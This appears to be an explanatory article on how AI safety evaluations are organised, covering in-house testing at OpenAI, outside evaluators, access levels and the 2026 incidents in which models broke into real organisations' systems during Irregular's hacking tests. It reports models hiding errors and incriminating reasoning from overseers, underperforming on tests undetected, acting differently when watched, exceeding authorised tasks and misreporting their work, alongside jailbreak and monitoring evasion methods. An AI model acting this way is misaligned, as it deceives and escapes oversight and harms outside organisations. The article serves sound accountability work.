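# How AI safety evaluation is organised: in-house teams, outside evaluators and shared testing

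## Safety evaluations and the ways of organising them

An AI safety evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether the protections around it hold. Some evaluations assess the company that built the model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train and release AI models, use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions. They publish some of their findings in a report called a system card.

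Developers' own staff do much of the safety testing of AI models. Outside firms, nonprofits and government institutes do some of it, and developers face growing pressure to let them do more. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators told NPR that there are no common standards for how they work with the companies they test or what their reports must include. The terms vary between engagements and affect what evaluators can find.

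### What an evaluation tests

In most evaluations, testers give the model a set of questions or a scenario and analyse what it does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" more widely, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" only for confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An "audit" is a systematic check of a company's records, technology and claims, and for the most advanced developers they want it to rest on non-public information. They warn that verification is limited on its own, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release gives a verifier almost nothing to check.

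A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one from October 2024, when Newton Cheng of Anthropic's in-house Frontier Red Team launched a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to hack into a computer or website and steal data. The targets were simulated, and within minutes one copy reported success. Such a result gives Anthropic some evidence about how much the model could help a criminal, but very little about whether it would hack anything unasked.

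A propensity evaluation looks at what a model tends to do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a current example, in which Apollo, a British organisation that concentrates on deception by AI models, will look for attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI has already found similar behaviour in one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, the model began leaving instructions for later versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

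Safeguard testing looks for ways around a model's protections. The most common kind is "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the model complies when it should refuse. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in this work. Brundage and colleagues describe a harder version that testers attempt less often, in which an attacker splits a harmful job across several accounts so that each request looks innocent. Special access would spoil this test, because the developer has to monitor the tester like any other customer. The tester does need legal protection for breaking the terms of use.

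A review of a company's practices may involve no new tests of the model. When Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, the nonprofit METR reviewed the company's methods, evaluation results and descriptions of the safeguards. METR has also read an unredacted safety document, which allowed it to state publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Such reviews are still rare. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture.

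A failure found by any of these tests is real, but the system may be capable of worse than the tests reveal. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to draw many conclusions from results beyond the settings of the test. Another problem is evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen does think there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it. That evidence comes from watching models, so how reassuring it is depends partly on whether Selsam is right.

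### Where in a model's life testing can happen

During training, the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Modern training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for outputs that score well. Testers who can see these rewards and the reasoning the model wrote while producing the outputs can check whether training is rewarding deception. Testers who arrive later can see only the resulting behaviour, if it appears, and have to guess at the cause. Checkpoints also help testers work out when a problem arose. If an early checkpoint behaves well and a later one does not, something between the two changed the model's behaviour.

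Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose during development, long before a final-checkpoint test would begin. Apollo was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing still holds.

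Between training a model and releasing it, the developer deploys it internally, and staff use it for work inside the company, often for a long time. According to Apollo Research, some of the most severe risks arise at this stage. A model with its own aims might set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Whether such an attempt succeeds depends heavily on the company, including how fully its monitors cover the places where the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Because the model has not been released, only the developer and the people it gives access to can test it at this stage.

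Pre-deployment testing, in the last days or weeks before release, is better suited to risks from how the public might use a model. It can show that a model gives dangerous help with hacking or biology, or that its refusals are easy to get around, while the developer still has time to act. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes have found problems at this stage that developers fixed before release.

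After a model is released, anyone with an account can test it, and academics do. But the developer keeps changing it through further training, adjustments that make it cheaper to run, or new ways of coordinating several copies inside one product. Any such change can make an earlier result out of date, and developers often don't let outsiders test again before making it. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of checks to how fast the thing being checked changes. They propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, conducting a fresh review after each major training run, release or serious incident, and automatically monitoring the model's day-to-day behaviour.

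### Four kinds of access

How much testers can learn at any of these points depends on what they are allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) took three categories of access from software testing (black-box, grey-box and white-box) and added "outside-the-box" access, which covers everything around the model. The table follows the later version by Brundage and colleagues, in which grey-box access includes black-box access and white-box access includes both.

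| Access | What the tester sees | The question it lets the tester answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only, in reply to inputs the tester writes | What does the model do when someone asks it this? |
| Grey-box | Some inner workings as well, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words | What reasoning or internal signals lie behind an answer? |
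| White-box | The full weights (the numbers the model learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while running) and its architecture | What inside the model produces a behaviour, and does it hold abilities that ordinary prompts fail to bring out? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and company documents | How did the behaviour arise, and do the company's controls work as it claims? |

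Researchers do not fully agree on the boundaries between types of access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, brief extra training that can bring out dormant abilities, as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access. It is therefore worth checking whether a developer that advertises "white-box access" lets testers retrain the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined and works whatever the system's design. Queries are also easy to repeat, unlike a company's hiring decisions, for example. The paper even claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

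That last claim looks too strong for current models, even apart from evaluation awareness. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes swap in a compressed or weaker version of a model when their servers are overloaded, and sometimes update a model halfway through a test, without telling the tester. Casper and colleagues raise the more basic objection that no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which questions the tester thought of, and a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour) will usually go undetected. A developer that knows the questions can also patch the answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be the least an audit should accept and still be too little for a rigorous one.

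In January 2026 most outside evaluators who tested leading models still had only black-box access. Developers have reason to be cautious, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, which lets testers run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. Access has widened since then, at least for a few organisations. The four outside groups that OpenAI signed up in November 2026 may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

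### Who does the testing

Eight arrangements are in use or on the way:

- An in-house team consists of the developer's own staff, like the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic.
- A paid contractor is a firm that the developer hires, usually for a speciality; Irregular, for example, tests hacking ability.
- A nonprofit evaluator such as METR tests models or reviews safety work without a profit motive, and lives on donations, developers' fees or a mixture of the two.
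- A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models with public money.
- In an exchange between developers, two competitors test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.
- A consortium is a body in which several organisations build, pay for or run evaluations together.
- An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside the developer with some access to its systems, records and people; Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months.
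- An auditor under law checks a developer's claims and practices because a statute requires it, an arrangement that California and dozens of countries want to make mandatory, as Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports.

One organisation can appear under several of these headings. Apollo tested OpenAI's models from outside for years before it agreed to send staff into the company, and the same people may be able to answer quite different questions from inside.

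### Five measures for comparing them

The eight forms differ in depth, independence, expertise, cost and responsiveness to release schedules. Any of these terms can be used as vague praise, so each needs a definition that someone could check against a contract or a published report.

Depth is how much of the model and the company the testers could examine. It shows in the kind of access they had, the stages of the model's life they covered, and the working days and computing power they could use. Access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, one with its safeguards largely removed, also matters because a refusal can hide an ability. Brundage and colleagues combine several of these factors in four AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale of how much confidence an audit can give.

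Independence splits into four questions, and an arrangement can do well on one and badly on another.

Evaluators can lose their independence when the companies they evaluate pay them. The standard example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Benefits other than money can also create a conflict of interest. METR says that it takes no fees from AI companies, but it told readers of one report that access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products gave it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship", as quoted by NPR.

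A developer that is free to choose its evaluator can look for a lenient one, and an evaluator that hopes for access to the developer's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

Whoever sets the scope of an evaluation decides which models, dates and claims the evaluator may examine, and whether it can follow up on something unexpected. In the Apollo pilot, access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

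UA.News reports that Apollo is free to publish its own conclusions, but that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo includes.

Expertise means that the evaluators know the subject, such as virology, hacking or the inner workings of models. One can judge it by who they were, what they had done before, and whether they found anything the developer's own team had missed. Such experts are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, counts a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are probably a few hundred full-time specialists on the most advanced models. This scarcity makes it harder to find independent evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. As a partial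 remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical jobs in an audit but not lead it.

The cost of an audit covers fees, computing power and staff time on both sides. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit that lasts from several weeks to a few months, about $1 million or more for a deeper one over many months, and several million dollars a year for continuous access with specialised technical checks. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these figures, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. A developer may also lose time relative to competitors that skip the audit.

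An evaluator is responsive to release schedules if its findings arrive while they can still change a decision. The relevant facts are how much notice the evaluator got, how many days it had with the model before release, and whether it could test again after an update. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days for OpenAI's Astra model, cut back the scope of its assessment, and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that at least 20 are often necessary. A record of how quickly an evaluator reported should therefore include what it left out to meet the date.

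## In-house testing at OpenAI

OpenAI bases its release decisions mainly on tests by its own staff. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, describes how the company uses the results to reach a decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging its newest model by the 2025 thresholds.

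### From a test result to a release decision

The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to it. To be tracked, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also be beyond what people could cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo.

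Each tracked ability has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
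| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

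A model that reaches the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's preparedness team is responsible for forecasting and measuring these abilities, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Testers try to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could, using the most powerful settings, the best available software for letting the model work with tools, and a version that almost never refuses. The framework still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out.

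OpenAI runs automated tests on every new frontier model before release. For each test, staff set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI can check these scores with slower "deep dives", such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies in biology.

The automated results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deep dive. It considers how sound the test was as well as the score, so a high score alone doesn't settle the question. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a report on safeguards, which sets out how severe harm could come about, what protects against it, how well the protections work and how much risk is left. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the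 safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more restricted release.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group has much less power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make a decision without it, and the framework states that the group can't "filibuster".

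The central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the 2025 version clearer than the old one but objected that it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". That objection seems right, since the framework specifies who must see which evidence but leaves them to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

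The 2025 version also loosened OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI can now release a model rated High if it has safeguards, and it can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It may lower them only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, admits the change publicly, and keeps its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

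### Cybersecurity in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Treating a model as High is a weaker claim than finding that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards to start when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding.

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next threshold, Critical. Staff had run the decisive tests over the previous few days and reached the conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

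On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so staff built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript). Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

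The expert tests are stronger evidence here than the perfect score on ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. But as OpenAI describes them, the expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether the results met the threshold, and it chose the more cautious reading.

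In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its limits on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch some of the remaining 8.5%, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Staff also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

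The findings of Critical and of adequate safeguards therefore appeared on the same day, and the instruction to halt development never clearly took effect. OpenAI held back a good deal of work in August, including its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI had also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. These events show that a company that decides when a model has crossed a threshold also has some control over when the consequences begin, though they don't show that OpenAI delayed the finding until the safeguards were ready.

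OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reported that its own staff had found Astra better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could also do badly on an evaluation without getting caught when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. But testers read a model's reasoning partly to learn whether its good behaviour is genuine, so the finding makes Astra's clean record in the simulation harder to interpret.

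OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese account of an AFP report. Both results may be correct for the conditions in which each side tested, but the release-day documents gave only OpenAI's.

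### How OpenAI brings in outsiders

The framework calls for outside testing of a model's dangerous abilities only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of this work.

Outside organisations can run independent evaluations with their own methods, usually on an early checkpoint. OpenAI has arranged these since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they covered hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods. Some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's reasoning.

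Outsiders can also review OpenAI's methods without repeating its tests. OpenAI arranged such a review before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights anyone can download. To find out whether a criminal could retrain the models to reach High in biology or hacking, its staff tried to do it themselves. Over several weeks, outside reviewers examined the approach and results and recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. It chose a review because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and skills to run such experiments. That is a good practical reason, but the reviewers were still checking results that only OpenAI had produced.

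The last form is probing by subject experts. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only version. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios and scored how useful the help would be to a novice and to someone like themselves. Experts notice errors that an automated test would miss, but their scores for novices are estimates because no novices took part.

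All these outsiders sign non-disclosure agreements. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, testers need its written approval before they publish anything, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published findings after such a review, but readers can't see whether OpenAI refused or cut anything. OpenAI offers payment to every assessor, which some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

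Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that such arrangements leave developers in control of what outsiders test, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. This is largely true of OpenAI's 2025 terms, although outside evaluators did choose their own methods. The embedded assessments OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026 change some of these terms.

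### The 2025 report of shortened testing

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

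OpenAI accepted that testing had become faster but disputed that it had become worse. In its revised framework, published the same month, it said that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up. Automation can shorten the time it takes to run several thousand questions without losing anything, but it saves much less time on a laboratory study, or on the work of an expert who needs a few weeks to think of the right attack. Whether the shorter schedule did any damage therefore depends on how much of that slower work OpenAI dropped, which can't be determined from either side's account.

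Outsiders can't determine how long OpenAI's tests took. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its tests on major releases, but doesn't commit it to publishing their duration. Outside evaluators can fill a small part of the gap by publishing the dates of their own tests.

The report describes OpenAI in early 2025, when the company judged that even its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI was willing to delay Astra while it strengthened the safeguards. Outside testers are still under pressure, however, since SecureBio had four days with Astra.

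### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to release it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In OpenAI's own tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Rai also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and misreported what it had done in some tests.

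These are faults in what the model tends to do, and the 2025 framework has no threshold for them. It lists deception aimed at undermining safeguards as a subject for research, and deception alone doesn't make a model High or Critical. Deceptiveness counts against release mainly when a model has other dangerous abilities, because OpenAI must then show that the model won't misuse them on its own. By autumn the company had added requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release, and that OpenAI demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

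The decision is good evidence that in-house tests can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a flagship product shortly before its annual developer conference, and it had little to gain from inventing faults in its own model. But it also had strong commercial reasons to hold back that September, whatever it thought about safety. Its agents had recently gained unauthorised access to American government websites, an Australian health statistics portal and Hugging Face, so releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been a serious risk to the business. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model looked profitable and its faults were unlikely to cause embarrassment.

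Outsiders can check even less about this case than about the story on testing times. They cannot test a model that OpenAI does not share, and the framework promises published results only for major deployments. If an outside evaluator did test GPT-6.1 Astra, terms like those OpenAI published in 2025 would prevent it from releasing the results without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen short of the company's bar, but in Rai's account she gave no figure for the bar or the model's score. The model's successor, GPT-6.2, allows a partial check, because outsiders who get access to it can look for the same faults. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation.

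### How the in-house team measures up

OpenAI's staff have more access to its models than anyone else. They can test a model at any stage of training and compare it with records of real use inside the company. For Astra, they ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, which an outsider couldn't repeat without those records. But staff with full access can still fail to look in the right place. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The July attack on Hugging Face began in one of the company's hacking evaluations.

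In-house teams also have expertise that few outsiders can match, at least in running large experiments on models. OpenAI still recruits biology specialists from outside the company.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also says that securing its research systems has caused "great cost and delays".

OpenAI can respond to a problem with its models faster than any outside evaluator, who would have to persuade the company to order a stop. On 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet through a badly configured network service. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November post. The same report describes a new control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds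 of an order to stop.

OpenAI's in-house testing has little independence, because the company that gains from a release also employs the testers, sets the scope, judges the results and chooses what to publish. Some of its findings are still more credible than others. When OpenAI reports that a model is dangerous or that its reasoning has become harder to monitor, it is speaking against its commercial interest, so there is little reason to disbelieve it. But its claims that a model is safe enough to sell need support from someone who has nothing to gain from the sale.

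## A paid contractor: Irregular and the tests that reached real companies

Developers also hire specialist firms to test their models. One is Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Irregular tests how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack and how well the model itself withstands attacks. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led an $80 million investment in the company in 2025, and Irregular has said that it earns "millions" a year, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

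Irregular specialises in building realistic targets. It simulates the networks of whole companies, whereas Anthropic's first hacking tests, in February 2025, used Cybench, a set of 40 separate challenges. In one of Irregular's tests, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company, and has to explore the company's systems, find private keys, take data from a database and avoid detection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that outside partners offer more varied scenarios than Anthropic could build alone. Irregular can also use the same scenario for several customers, which should cost each of them less than building their own.

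According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the usual turnaround for an assessment is 48 to 72 hours, and each one involves at least thousands of simulated attacks by the new model and at least one other model for comparison.

Other commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI raised $40 million in 2026 and has gone from 8 staff to about 30.

### The intrusions of 2026

During Irregular's tests in 2026, models from all four of its big customers broke into real organisations' systems. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The simulated networks were connected to the internet, though the developers believed they were not.

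The earliest known intrusion happened in January, during a test of an unfinished version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Others followed from April, and in May Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. The developers did not learn of the intrusions until late July.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular had no part in it, although some news reports have linked the company to the attack. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified intrusions into three organisations. It told Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

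On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that had happened in or through Irregular's test environment. In the one with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into another organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September, Anthropic also disclosed the January incident and said that Irregular had built that test.

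Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models were also involved. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that a model had exploited a basic security flaw in a real website, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta disclosed an intrusion by one of its models on 5 August, having also learned of it from Irregular. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model access to the internet, and that the model had then exploited a flaw in another company's service.

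Google did not comment publicly until 18 September. It had seen no need to because its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of reports in the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said Gemini had guessed credentials for websites it took to be part of the test and had stopped in all three cases. Irregular replied that its other customers had already reported the same issue and that it had notified all the developers concerned in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

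### Who was supposed to isolate the tests

In Anthropic's case, Irregular built the test environments and Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic says it regularly runs these tests before a release. Neither company checked beforehand that internet access was blocked.

The companies describe the cause differently. Meta attributed the mistake to Irregular, while Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and its partner. Irregular calls the internet access unintentional, but it also plans to agree on each test's setup more clearly with customers to prevent misunderstandings. It is still unclear whether someone left a connection open by accident or whether Irregular and its customers had different ideas about what the test should allow. A technical check before each run would catch an accident, but preventing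 a misunderstanding would take a written agreement about what the model may reach.

Two further faults made the open connection more dangerous. In one scenario, Irregular's engineers had given the fictional company a name that matched a real web address, and their background check had missed the match. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. In several runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and looked for another way to reach it, by which point the test was no longer measuring what Irregular had designed it to measure.

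The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching live would have had time to step in. But Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. The company had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had relied almost entirely on the configuration of the test environment for protection.

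Irregular says the intrusions were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking test are also full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools constantly raise alerts. Anthropic's first search found a similarly low rate, 6 runs out of 141,006, though not all of those runs necessarily used Irregular's tests.

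This excuse is weaker than it sounds. If every assessment involves thousands of simulations, a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs could turn up every few assessments. A monitor also doesn't need to understand an attack to notice that a supposedly sealed network is sending traffic to the internet. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that such monitoring was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

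Searching old records also proved unreliable. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of test runs that also had internet access. The company found the missing runs in August, while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records from its testing and training, and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

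### One supplier, four developers

Developers that use the same contractor can share the cost of rare expertise, but one mistake by the contractor can affect them all. Four competing developers used Irregular, and all four had models break into real systems during its tests. If each developer had built its own test environments, some would probably have made errors too, but it is unlikely that all four would have made the same one within a few months.

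Irregular traces the intrusions to one test scenario and says that they are "not materially separate incidents". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents it disclosed in July came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching company name. Their common factor was the open internet connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, which is surely right for the organisations whose systems the models entered.

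Adding up the four disclosures does not give a reliable count of victims, because the same victim may appear in several of them. Models from different developers attacked the same real company, whose name matched that of Irregular's fictional target. Irregular has not published a total.

The arrangement helped the developers once Anthropic had found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday, and OpenAI knew by Wednesday. Irregular also told Meta and Google, which might not have found out otherwise. But the warning began with Anthropic's review, which an unrelated incident at a competitor had prompted. Although Irregular was better placed than any of its customers to notice a pattern across their models, it didn't notice one until Anthropic got in touch.

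Other kinds of tester made serious mistakes over the same summer. METR (2026) reported that a researcher's compromised machine had caused a surge in use of an AI company's models that was not part of any evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access and found that some had gone outside the limits of its test. OpenAI's own evaluation led to the attack on Hugging Face. These cases give little reason to think paid contractors are unusually careless, but a contractor's mistake can reach more developers at once.

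Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single badly configured test environment raises questions about how suppliers are managed, whereas four developers losing control of four models would raise questions about what the models can do. Irregular similarly says the intrusions reveal nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic also initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model.

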